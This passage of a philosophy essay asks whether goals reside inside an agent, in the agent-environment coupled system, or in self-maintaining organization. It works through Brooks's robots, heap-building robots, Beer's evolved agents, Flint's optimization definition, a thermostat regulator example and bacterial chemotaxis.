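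Toto does seem to represent its goal, though. The active unit stands for a place, and its activity helps cause Toto to go there. Brooks would probably answer that this isn't an explicit representation, because it isn't a symbol that some other part of the system reads and manipulates. That may be right, but it makes his position narrower than it first sounds. He denies that goals need to be statements in a central store, and some robots could still have internal goals in another form.

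Müller (2007) argues in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI systems, and that Brooks gives up central control rather than representation. Kirsh makes a related point about the signals in the robots' wires, many of which vary with things outside, such as the edges of objects. If that is enough for representation, then Brooks accepts representations too. By this generous standard, even Braitenberg's vehicle represents light, but it still doesn't represent *reaching* the light, which is what an internalist about goals needs.

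The robot Herbert seemed to plan paths and build maps but did neither. Brooks concluded that observers very easily attribute more complicated internal structure to a system than it has, and that they impute central control to such robots. His claim is about structure, so it doesn't follow that observers impute the goal as well. Herbert does tend to bring cans home, even though it has no map.

### Heaps that no robot was trying to build

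Herbert's designer gave it rules intended to make it fetch cans. But in an experiment Maris and te Boekhorst published in 1996, robots gathered cubes into heaps even though their only rule was to avoid obstacles they detected.

In Maris and te Boekhorst's experiment, robots with six infrared sensors for detecting obstacles moved around a square arena with cubes in it. The sensors left a blind spot directly in front, so a robot that met a cube head-on didn't detect it and pushed it along until a sensor picked up something else, such as another cube off to one side. The robot then turned away, as its rule required, and left the first cube near the second. Enough of these encounters produced heaps. In their subtitle, Maris and te Boekhorst call this "heap formation through behavioral error". They counted cubes that ended up against a wall as lost. *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects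 by Multiple Robots*, by Song, Kim and Shell, compares this setup with later ones.

It isn't obvious that heaps should grow, because robots can also knock cubes out of them. A theory by Kazadi and colleagues, which Song and colleagues apply to robots of their own, gives a condition. For heaps of $n$ objects, let

$$g(n) = \frac{\text{number of objects that robots remove}}{\text{number of objects that robots deposit}}.$$

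If $g(n)$ keeps falling as $n$ rises, large heaps grow and small ones shrink until only one heap is left. For example, robots might remove eight cubes for every ten they add to a heap of three, but only two for every ten they add to a heap of twelve.

Song and colleagues' robots were about as simple. In the basic version, a robot drives straight ahead and makes a random turn when something presses its bumper. One box is too light to press the bumper but two are heavy enough, so the robot pushes a single box until it runs into another. Five robots and 20 boxes spent 90 minutes in an octagonal arena 4.5 meters across. In each of three trials the robots formed clusters, but mostly against the walls, which trigger the bumper much as a very large heap of boxes would.

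Song and colleagues wanted the boxes to end up in one cluster in the middle, so they added a sensor to the side of the robot and programmed two new ways of moving. Robots called twisters and diggers both strike the corner of a box to pry it off the wall, but twisters then head toward the center while diggers keep following the wall. Two twisters and three diggers produced a single large cluster in the middle in all three trials. Five diggers without twisters pried boxes loose but rarely moved them inward, and this was the only mix for which $g(n)$ did not fall steadily. The robots could not tell a wall from a box and had no representation of the center.

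In this later experiment the heap was clearly the researchers' goal, since they adjusted the robots until they got it. Maris and te Boekhorst also seem to have had heaps in mind, or they would have had no reason to call the cubes at the wall lost.

It is much harder to say that heaping was the goal of each robot. One way to check is to ask whether better information would help the robots make heaps, as better light sensors should help a Braitenberg vehicle find its lamp. If Maris and te Boekhorst had filled the blind spot with a seventh sensor, their robots would have steered around every cube and made no heaps. The same rule would have been better at avoiding obstacles, which suggests that avoidance is a more plausible purpose for it than heaping.

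The goal could also belong to the group of robots together with its arena. If someone scattered a heap, the robots would presumably build another, so the whole setup has some persistence and plasticity. But a marble in a bowl has both too, and people who deny that the marble has a goal have little reason to say the setup has one.

Nanowerk (2026) describes a fleet of antlike robots that leave and respond to light signals. They can both build structures and dismantle them using minimal rules. Someone who inferred the fleet's goal from its results would have to say that the goal was sometimes to build a structure and sometimes to dismantle one.

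### Kirsh's objection: tasks that need concepts

Kirsh accepts that a "startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, even some jigsaw puzzles. If the shapes of the pieces leave few enough options, a person can finish the puzzle by looking carefully, and the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. Kirsh calls this situation-determined behavior. He objects that Brooks extends it to nearly everything people do, and he puts Brooks's estimate at 97 percent.

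For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to pick out what different things have in common and combine it freely with other ideas, including ideas about what isn't the case. Someone with the concept *red* understands that both apples and paint can be red, and can wonder whether some other object is red too. Taking advice, drawing analogies, leaving oneself reminders and imagining what might happen all rely on concepts. Kirsh thinks these activities are neither rare nor too slow to control behavior. A person putting together a sentence, for example, chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds.

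Herbert can pursue only what its sensors can currently detect. It heads for a can because its laser scanner detects one. A request to fetch the can that someone will leave in the kitchen tomorrow, or to skip any office where the cans were full last week, involves things that no current reading reveals. The philosopher Andy Clark called such tasks "representation-hungry". *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) recounts that he expected internal models to become more common as tasks dealt more with what is distant, abstract or nonexistent.

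The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers versatile agents but not agents with a single goal. Toto, which could go to any landmark it knew, had a map, while Herbert, which had only one errand, did not. This is the pattern one would expect from the theorem, though two robots are a small sample.

Brooks answered worries about scaling by saying that nobody yet knew whether his approach would extend to arbitrarily complex systems, and that the defenders of symbolic AI couldn't show that theirs would either. He could also point to progress. An early six-legged robot with 12 motors and 20 sensors walked over rough ground, and its successor had 23 motors and more than 150 sensors. But these replies concern bodies and sensors, and Kirsh's doubts were about thought. Brooks mainly predicted that thought would emerge by itself as robots coped with more complicated worlds. He denied that his approach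 would need a layer of traditional reasoning on top, although the 2020 retrospective also quotes him calling the two approaches "somewhat complementary".

Kirsh's argument that reactive robots are limited in what they can do seems strong, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for internalists. One robot that reaches a goal without representing it is enough to refute the claim that reaching a goal always requires representing it, even if that robot could never play chess.

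### The designer's share

Another objection is that the goal was represented in the designer's head. Connell knew that Herbert would work in offices with doorways, that cans would be upright and that a compass would work there. He wrote the rules for getting home with this in mind. Brooks had complained that in traditional AI the researchers do the abstraction and leave the programs little to do but search. A critic could similarly say that Herbert's designer did the planning and left the robot to carry it out.

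Brooks can reply that the wiring fits a type of environment rather than a single room. His laboratory did not allow the surroundings to be altered to suit the robots, which had to cope with visitors, moved furniture, changes in lighting and sensors that drifted out of adjustment. These conditions cover much of what a robot could meet in an office, but not everything. A strong magnet near the compass, for example, would probably have kept Herbert from finding its way home.

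Another reply is that the origin of a mechanism doesn't settle what is in it now. Natural selection fitted insects' nervous systems to their surroundings, often with specialized sensors that reduce the processing the animal has to do, and no one infers that the insect's goals are in its ancestors. Internalists should be especially willing to accept this, since Hubinger and colleagues reason the same way about programmers and trained networks. Likewise, Connell's intention to collect cans stopped mattering once he had finished wiring the robot.

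That leaves internalists with two options. They can keep their definition and say that Herbert has no goal and is a more elaborate version of the bottle cap. But then a machine can search for something, pick it up and carry it home without having a goal, and watching what a system does becomes a much less reliable way to find out whether it has one. Or they can say that Herbert's goal is spread across all of its wiring. Then someone reading the wiring would find a rule that starts the arm when the wheels stop and another that turns left at a southbound door, but would need to know about the cans and the building to work out what the rules were for.

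## The view that goals belong to the coupled system

If nobody can tell what Herbert's rules are for without knowing about the cans and the building, perhaps the goal of collecting cans belongs to the robot and the office together. The most developed versions of this idea use dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. A dynamical system has state variables, which change according to a fixed rule, and parameters, which influence that change but are unaffected by it. For a swinging pendulum, the angle and speed are state variables and the length of the rod is a parameter.

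Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, calls two dynamical systems coupled when some parameters of each depend on state variables of the other. His example is a steam engine and its governor. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms tipped with metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing out and up and partly close the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Engine speed is a state variable of the engine and a parameter of the governor. The angle of the arms is a state variable of the governor, and it sets the valve, which is a parameter of the engine.

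The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a device can control something without representing it. One of his reasons, as Wheeler recounts, was that the angle of the arms both affects the engine's speed and is affected by it. That seems weak, because a speedometer represents a car's speed even though its reading can lead the driver to slow down. His better reason is that the angle matches the speed only while the engine runs steadily, and the governor matters most when the speed is changing.

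### Agent and environment as one system

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models an agent and its environment as a pair of this kind. In symbols,

$$\dot{x}_A = A(x_A;\, S(x_E)), \qquad \dot{x}_E = E(x_E;\, M(x_A)).$$

Here $x_A$ is the state of the agent, $x_E$ is the state of the environment, and a dot means rate of change. The function $S$ describes how the environment affects the agent through its senses, and $M$ describes how the agent affects the environment through its movements. The equation on the left is not enough to predict what the agent will do, because it contains the state of the environment. Beer therefore attributes the agent's behavior to the interaction of the two systems.

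Beer also defines an agent's fit to its environment as a property of the two together. The agent fits if the path their joint state takes over time, called a trajectory, satisfies a given constraint. For an animal, the constraint might be that its body temperature stays within a range. A polar bear that meets this constraint in the Arctic could violate it in the Sahara without any change in the rule that governs the bear. Beer applied the framework to a legged agent, producing a controller that made it walk and then analyzing how the controller worked. Walking suits the framework well because legs move a body forward only if the ground pushes back.

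### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer studied a task that seems to require more knowledge than walking does. A simulated agent moves left and right as objects fall toward it, and it has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. It has seven distance sensors and a network of 14 artificial neurons. Seven of the neurons receive the sensor signals, two drive the agent left and right, and five sit in between. Instead of choosing the connections himself, Beer used simulated evolution, which tries out many networks and keeps varying the ones that do best. The resulting agent was good at both catching circles and avoiding diamonds.

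De Pinedo and Noble report in *Mind/body problems?* that Beer examined the agent closely and found no circle or diamond detectors, such as a neuron or group of neurons that becomes active when a circle is falling. He also found nothing that resembled a representation of either shape.

Beer explained the behavior by plotting three variables together. Clark's *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* lists them as the height of the object, the agent's horizontal position relative to it, and the output of one neuron in the middle of the network. They come from the environment, the body and the brain, and the plot treats them alike. Each falling object traces a curve through this space, and telling circles from diamonds just means that the curves for the two shapes end in different places. Beer concluded that the distinction arises over time, once the network is in its body and the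 body is in the arena, and that the network by itself does not "know" the difference.

The network must be in different states at the end, as an internalist might point out, since it sends different commands to the motors, but this difference comes late. Beer counted a decision as made once the agent had irreversibly committed itself, which happened only shortly before it had to act. By then the agent's own movements had helped determine what its sensors picked up, so the network's final state is both a product and a cause of the behavior.

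Clark raises a more troubling case, in which a child playing the same game moves toward a diamond while knowing that this is a mistake. Similarly, someone might read and understand a "do not flush" sign and flush anyway. In both cases, something in the person represented the right outcome, but the person acted out of habit. Clark suspects that treating every variable alike hides the difference between factors that simply affect an action and factors that affect it by changing what the person thinks. He doesn't insist that the second kind are all in the brain, since people also keep track of a goal with their fingers or with pen and paper.

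The only sign that Beer's agent aims at circles is that it ends up under them, whereas a person can have a goal that their behavior never shows. This seems to me the best reason not to generalize from the agent to people.

De Pinedo and Noble make the opposite criticism of Beer. They want him to keep words like "knowledge" and "meaning" and apply them to the agent and its environment together. They also point out that he had to describe his agent as a circle catcher to explain it. Someone who saw only the equations would struggle to work out that the activity was for catching circles, and might never do so. So even if the goal belongs to the coupled system, describing how that system changes does not state the goal.

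### Systems that keep ending up in the same place

Coupling alone can't be enough for a goal, because a satellite is coupled to the Earth and nobody thinks the pair is trying to do anything. In the later essay *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer says that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak by itself to be a scientific theory of anything. The view therefore needs a further criterion to distinguish coupled systems that have goals from those that don't.

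Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system still does so after something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a sealed chamber that contains builders, food, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents tend to turn into a house. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up another one.

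The satellite fails the test because a push puts it into a new orbit, and it does not tend to return to the old one. A capped bottle of water also fails. The water stays inside, but nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. Flint can therefore exclude the bottle cap without considering whether it runs a search algorithm, which is the criterion Hubinger and colleagues use.

His definition covers everything in the chamber, without dividing it into an optimizer and a part being optimized. He thinks many systems have no such division. A tree, for example, grows toward its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down. The tree's DNA doesn't direct all this by itself, since it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to the copies in a few cells would hardly affect the tree.

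Daniel Filan asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, because the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system that needs the liver, and he thinks there is no further fact about which part does the optimizing.

Yet Flint allows that some systems divide much more neatly than others. A robot carrying a vase across a room can recover when someone moves the vase, but a tiny change to its circuits may stop it altogether. A different tiny change, to the memory that stores the destination, would make it carry the vase somewhere else, whereas no change that small would redirect a ball in a valley. He calls the ability to be redirected this way retargetability and suggests that it may point to something like an agent.

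Retargetability alone does not show which part of a system holds its goal. Internalists could argue that a thermostat's dial contains a goal representation, even though it takes the whole house to pursue the goal, because a small turn of the dial changes the temperature at which the house settles. But putting a warm lamp beside the thermostat also changes that temperature, making the rest of the house settle lower, and nobody would say that the lamp holds the goal. The dial is special partly because people made it to set the temperature.

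Flint's definition also has the problem of covering the marble in the bowl. He accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. If a robot joins the ball in the valley and lifts it over any barrier, the system can cope with more kinds of disturbance and so optimizes more robustly. *Defining optimization* likewise counts such simple systems as optimizers, though boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. That is reasonable for a definition of optimization, but it is not enough to define goals. Flint himself classes the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent.

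### One thermostat in three rooms

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* gives a version of the coupled-system view that is simple enough to work through by hand. Time passes in steps. At each step, the agent acts according to its state, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. If the agent is in state $x$ and the environment in state $y$, the next joint state is

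$$h(x,y) = (u(x,s),\, y'), \qquad \text{where } (y',s) = e(y, r(x)).$$

The function $r$ gives the agent's action, $e$ gives the environment's new state $y'$ and the reading $s$, and $u$ gives the agent's new state.

An observer then picks a *good set*, the joint states that count as success. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* calls the agent a good regulator if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. Because the good set consists of joint states, the definition covers both a thermostat that controls a room's temperature and an animal that controls its own.

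Suppose a room can have four temperatures, 1 to 4. Heating raises the temperature by 1 and no heating lowers it by 1, except that it can't go above 4 or below 1. The thermostat switches the heating on when it reads 2 or below and off when it reads 3 or above. The good set contains every joint state in which the temperature is 2 or 3.

If the thermostat is on and the room is at 2, the heater warms the room to 3 and the thermostat switches off. The room then cools to 2 and the thermostat switches on again. The pair alternates between (on, 2) and (off, 3) forever, so these two joint states form a regulating set.

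Now suppose someone wires the thermostat to a cooler, so that switching it on lowers the temperature by 1 and switching it off lets the room warm by 1. Or suppose the temperature never changes. The table gives the next joint state in each room from each of the four joint states in the good set.

| Now | Next, with a heater | Next, with a cooler | Next, at constant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, 2 | off, 3 | on, 1 | on, 2 |
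| off, 3 | on, 2 | off, 4 | off, 3 |
| off, 2 | on, 1 | off, 3 | on, 2 |
| on, 3 | off, 4 | on, 2 | off, 3 |

With the cooler, there is no regulating set, even though the thermostat's rule is the same as before. The states (on, 2) and (off, 3) leave the good set immediately. The other two leave one step later, because they lead to these states.

At constant temperature, the whole good set is a regulating set for any controller. A thermostat with a broken switch, or one that followed the opposite rule, would do just as well. It seems wrong to credit the thermostat for this, although it is a good regulator by the definition.

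A regulating set only requires the pair to stay among the good states, whereas Flint's definition requires it to return to them. The heated room does return, because all eight joint states lead to the regulating set within two steps. It recovers even if someone opens a window and lets the temperature fall to 1. At constant temperature, a room that somehow got to 1 would stay there. If the coupled system's success is meant to show something about the thermostat, the test should therefore require recovery as well. Trying a different controller would also help. In the heated room, a thermostat stuck on would leave the temperature at 4, and one stuck off would leave it at 1.

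### Beliefs for thermostats and doorstops

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* points out that their proof covered only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. It then changes the definition of having a model and proves a result that holds for all regulators.

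The new result is that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and acting on them. To find the beliefs for a given agent state, the observer lists the environment states paired with that state in the regulating set. For the thermostat in the heated room, "on" is paired only with 2 and "off" only with 3. The observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 2 when the thermostat is on and at 3 when it is off.

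These beliefs also have to change sensibly. A person who believes that the room is at 2 and turns on the heater expects a temperature of 3, and when she reads 3, she believes that the room is at 3. The thermostat's attributed beliefs always change in the same way, because the pair never leaves the regulating set, so the next environment state is always among those that go with the agent's next state. The regulating set also lies inside the good set, so the agent counts as believing at every step that its goal is satisfied, which nearly completes the proof.

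The observer here starts with the environment and the regulating set and derives the beliefs from them, whereas Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices.

The result applies even to a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one state, the theorem attributes to it a belief that never changes, which is that the door and everything around it are somewhere in the regulating set. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* calls this model trivial and doesn't recommend taking it seriously. A thermostat has two possible beliefs, and its sensor switches it from one to the other. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective would change as she questioned witnesses and ruled out suspects.

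The environment in the theorem can differ from the agent's actual environment. Internalists can therefore say that the thermostat wired to a cooler still wants a reading of 2 or 3 but falsely believes that its output runs a heater. On this account, when it switches on at 2, it expects to read 3 but instead reads 1, which its model rules out.

But the same rule supports another description. Suppose the good set for the room with the cooler is temperatures 1 and 4. Then (on, 1) and (off, 4) form a regulating set, because each of these joint states repeats. The thermostat can count as wanting the room to be at one of its extremes and knowing that its output runs a cooler. Its policy fits both descriptions equally well, so we need something besides the policy to choose between them.

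### Whether the room is part of what has the goal

Even if the thermostat can't succeed without the room, it doesn't follow that the goal is partly the room's. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have made a well-known objection of this kind to the claim that thinking extends into notebooks, pencils and other tools. Their objection also applies to goals.

In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa accuse their opponents of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Old thermostats contain a two-metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. The bending is closely coupled to the air in the room and to the air conditioner, but it doesn't extend into either of them. Similarly, a bowling ball knocks down pins only because of how it interacts with the alley, but its spin is not partly in the alley.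 In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa joke that on their opponents' view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*. He agrees that pencils don't think, but points out that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, and it is still part of a system that sees. For Clark, the relevant question is whether something is part of a larger system that thinks, and he argues that some kinds of coupling, though not all, can make it part of one. A defender of the coupled-system view can likewise say that the walls of a room are part of a system whose goal is to keep the room warm, without saying that the walls themselves have that goal.

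Adams and Aizawa accept that a brain and a tool can form a single causal process, but they deny that this makes it a single *cognitive* process, and they ask for an account of what makes a process cognitive. Their own answer is that cognition involves representations whose meaning does not derive from other meanings, unlike that of a stop sign, which derives from a convention. By this standard, the coupled-system view needs an account of what makes a process goal-directed. It can offer the pair's tendency to recover and end up among the good states.

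The objection then succeeds if having a goal is like bending or spinning, which happen in one object, but fails if having a goal is like keeping a room at a steady temperature, which does not happen in the strip. Adams and Aizawa show that coupling doesn't settle where goal-directedness resides, but their examples leave the question open.

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, tried to answer the objection with a simulation. They put two round agents in an empty, unlimited space. Each had two motors and two sound sensors and made a constant noise that the other could hear. Simulated evolution rewarded the agents for getting close to each other and staying close. The agents began with three neurons each, but Froese and colleagues removed two from each, evolved the agents a little further, and found that one neuron each was enough. The agents spiraled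 toward each other and collided repeatedly.

With no outside influence, the activity of a single neuron of this type settles at a fixed value. The neuron can't oscillate, and it can't be chaotic, because a smooth system needs at least three variables for chaos. A chaotic system never quite repeats, and tiny differences in its state grow quickly. The standard test for chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive if nearby states move apart. Froese and colleagues got −0.414 for an isolated neuron and 0.091, a mild form of chaos, for the same neuron during the interaction.

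They argue that this activity can't belong to the neuron alone, since the neuron could never produce it alone. To avoid counting everything that influences a system as part of it, they include a process only if it enables at least one other process in the system and is enabled by at least one. Beer had earlier made a two-neuron network chaotic by driving it with a regular outside signal. By this rule the signal was not part of that system, because the network had no effect on it, whereas the two agents affect each other.

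The rule gives sensible results for a thermostat at first. It includes the air in the room, because the heater warms the air and the air affects the sensor. It excludes sunlight as a one-way influence, because nothing in the house affects the sun. But it might also include the power station, which supplies the heater and adjusts its output to demand, so the system could still be rather large.

The experiment shows that an interaction can change what goes on inside an agent, and not only what the agent achieves, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. When Froese and colleagues let the agents pass through each other instead of colliding, the chaos vanished and the agents came to rest with their centers in exactly the same place. They had evolved to get close, and this is as close as they could get. So the goal didn't require the chaotic activity, which was supposed to show that the system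 extends beyond each agent. Froese and colleagues also say that they didn't search systematically for solutions and don't know how typical this one is.

### What counts as failure

I think the coupled-system view has more trouble accounting for failure than answering the charge of a fallacy. When the thermostat is wired to a cooler, all eight joint states of thermostat and room lead within two steps to (on, 1) or (off, 4), where the pair stays. If someone warms the room from 1 to 3 while the thermostat is on, the temperature goes back down to 1. By Flint's definition, the pair is an optimizing system whose targets are extreme cold and extreme heat. Most people would say the thermostat is failing to keep the room comfortable, but nothing in how the pair behaves makes this a failure.

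Defenders can correctly reply that the room is failing relative to the good set of temperatures 2 and 3, but the good set doesn't come from the behavior of the pair either. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* says that the good set describes what *should* happen, which an observer adds to the physical description. For a thermostat, the observer can take the standard from the people who installed it. Bacteria and polar bears have no installer, so if they can fail too, the standard must come from somewhere else, perhaps from what they need to stay alive.

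## The enactivist view that goals come from self-maintenance

Enactivists think the coupled-system view leaves out a difference between a thermostat and a bacterium. Both are coupled to their environments, but only the bacterium's survival depends on what it does. A thermostat wired to a cooler instead of a heater drives the room to an extreme, but this does the thermostat no harm, since it doesn't need the room to be at 20 degrees. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from its food starves and falls apart. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde conclude in *Defining Agency* that coupling through sensors and movement isn't enough for agency.

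Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium swimming toward water with more sugar. They say that the standard by which it succeeds or fails comes from the bacterium itself.

### Self-production

The idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing". In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make and break down components. These components continually regenerate the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. A bacterium, unlike a thermostat, makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces enzymes, which keep the metabolism going, and a membrane, which stops the enzymes from drifting away.

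In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a very simple self-maintaining system. Particles of raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, which can join into chains and which eventually decay. Sometimes a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst. Raw material can still get in, but the catalyst can't get out and loose links rarely do. When part of the loop decays, a loose link can fill the gap.

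In 1997, Varela resisted saying that the loop repairs itself in order to survive. He wrote that a cell acts on whatever is missing "so that" it can continue, but insisted that the phrase implied no teleology. A few years later, he and Andreas Weber published a paper in which, as Barrett puts it, teleology took center stage.

### Adaptivity

Self-production either continues or stops, which makes it a poor basis for goals. Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy reserve falls below 10 units, and the reserve is at 40 and falling. If the only standard is whether self-production continues, the bacterium is doing as well at 40 as at 80 or 11. But if it can register the decline and swim somewhere with more food in time, it treats some of the states in which it is alive as worse than others.

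Thompson (2011) describes adaptivity, a capacity Ezequiel Di Paolo named in 2005, as an organism's ability to monitor and regulate its self-production in response to conditions it registers as improving or deteriorating. On Thompson's account, bacteria swim toward higher concentrations of sucrose because it is food for them and more of it is better than less. Self-production alone can't explain why more is better, so the explanation relies on adaptivity.

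Barrett objects that the need to stay alive doesn't rank the many ways of staying alive, and thinks that adaptivity doesn't fully solve this problem. Adaptivity does rank some states, because a reserve of 40 is better when it is rising than when it is falling. But it ranks states only by how they affect survival, so it gives a well-fed animal no reason to play, for example, unless playing helps keep it alive.

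### Three conditions for agency

In 2009 Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition of agency. They began with the idea, shared by most existing definitions, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they drew three conditions.

The first requirement is individuality, meaning that a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Living things avoid this regress by producing their own boundaries, although Abel and colleagues would say that even here an observer has already made some choices.

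The system must also be the source of its interactions, a condition Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. The system doesn't have to supply the energy. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, but steers with small movements of its wings. Gravity acts the same way on someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives, but only the diver changed the conditions of the interaction by jumping. So an agent is coupled to its environment in Beer's sense, but also sometimes alters the terms of that coupling. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeler often has to choose what counts as altering the terms.

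The last condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its interactions according to norms that it generates or has made its own. Unlike a planet following the laws of nature, an agent can fail to do what its norms require. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says that in agents norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. On this view, the marble in the bowl would have an equilibrium but no goal.

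The 2009 paper applies the conditions to several cases, and only the bacterium meets all of them.

| Case | Individual | Source of the interaction | Norm from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
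| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full definition describes an organization that would meet all three conditions. It is a network in which each process depends on another and enables another, as in the rule of Froese and colleagues. Barandiaran and colleagues add that each process would run down if cut off from the rest, which puts something at stake. The system must also adjust its coupling with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

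López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, consider this account too permissive. They group it with theories that equate agency with robust self-stabilization, and object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable although the norms behind their stability have different origins. The thermostat seems an unfair example, because the 2009 definition already rules out norms that come only from a user. A candle flame is harder to exclude, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air, and these processes would stop without one another. The best reply is probably that a flame doesn't regulate anything, since it does nothing different when the wax is about to run out.

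In López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory, a system is goal-directed if it maintains the conditions for its survival. Being an agent takes more than regulation, because an agent must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures. Something could therefore be goal-directed without being an agent.

### What the bacterium and the pond each contribute

Varela distinguishes between an organism's environment, which a chemist could describe without mentioning the organism, and its world, which is the environment as it matters to the organism. Sucrose, for example, is a molecule that forms gradients and crosses membranes, but it is food only in the world of an organism whose metabolism can use it.

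Enactivists therefore place goal-directedness partly in the organism and partly in its relation to the environment. The norm comes from the organism, which has to keep its metabolism going. But sugar is food for the bacterium, and something it can pursue, only because of the relation between the bacterium and its environment. If a mutation left the bacterium unable to digest sucrose, the sugar would stop being food for it even though the pond was the same. If someone removed the sugar from the pond, the bacterium would still need energy but would have no gradient to climb.

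The enactivist view handles failure better than the coupled-system view. Suppose someone replaces the sugar with an indigestible chemical that also attracts the bacterium. The bacterium swims to where the chemical is most concentrated and starves there. The bacterium and pond are still an optimizing system in Flint's terms, but on the enactivist view the bacterium has failed by a standard that comes from its own metabolism.

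The enactivist answer also differs from the view that goals are inside the policy. Two bacteria could follow the same rule for swimming but digest different things, so that the same trip would feed one and starve the other. They differ in their digestion, which is part of the organism but not part of the policy.

### How bacteria steer

The bacterium is a good example only if its need for food affects how it swims. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) review the evidence on this in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. Rotating them one way drives it forward in a fairly straight run, and briefly rotating them the other way makes it tumble into a random new direction. It compares the current concentration of a chemical that attracts it with the concentration a short time earlier, then runs if the concentration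 is rising and tumbles otherwise. It therefore tends to move toward higher concentrations without any information about which direction they are in.

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published evidence that metabolism plays no part in this steering. *E. coli* swam toward some chemicals that it couldn't digest and ignored some that it digested thoroughly. Some mutants stopped swimming toward a chemical they could still digest. If Adler was right, a bacterium's sensors control its flagella much as a Braitenberg vehicle's light sensors control its wheels, and whether the sugar benefits the bacterium has no immediate effect on where it swims.

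Later experiments complicated this account. In another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the digestion of one attractant stopped the bacteria from swimming toward it, but they still swam toward other attractants. Igor Zhulin and his collaborators also observed *E. coli* swimming toward glycerol, which Adler had reported did not attract it.

Egbert and colleagues then simulated bacteria that had no sensors for food. The simulated metabolism made a product that helped to make more of itself, and the more of this product a bacterium contained, the more likely it was to tumble. So poorly fed bacteria wandered, while well-fed ones tumbled in place. When the researchers blocked the digestion of one resource, that resource stopped attracting the bacteria. A substance that interfered with their metabolism repelled them, even though they could not detect it directly.

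The model shows that metabolism *could* steer a cell, but it doesn't describe how any real species steers. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that simple forms of steering fail in some situations if they rely only on metabolism or only on external chemicals. He also points to experimental evidence that *E. coli* uses both.

When a bacterium's metabolism controls its swimming, the state of its self-maintenance helps cause the swimming, as the enactivist account requires. When sensors alone control it, the need for food may explain why natural selection kept the sensors, but that is a fact about the bacterium's ancestors. Barandiaran and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty. Their example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and they leave open what to say about reflexes that help an organism but operate independently of the rest of it. The standard example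 therefore supports the view for only some of what bacteria do.

### Goals that do not help survival

People plainly have some goals that are hard to derive from what their bodies need to stay alive. They go on hunger strike, climb dangerous mountains, and go out in the rain to buy cigarettes.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that the processes in a self-maintaining network don't have to be chemical. Habits can maintain themselves too. Smoking a cigarette after coffee one morning makes smoking one the next morning more likely, and an unpracticed habit tends to fade. A habit therefore needs certain conditions to persist, and these can conflict with what the body needs to survive. Barandiaran and Rama's work on sensorimotor teleology develops this kind of account.

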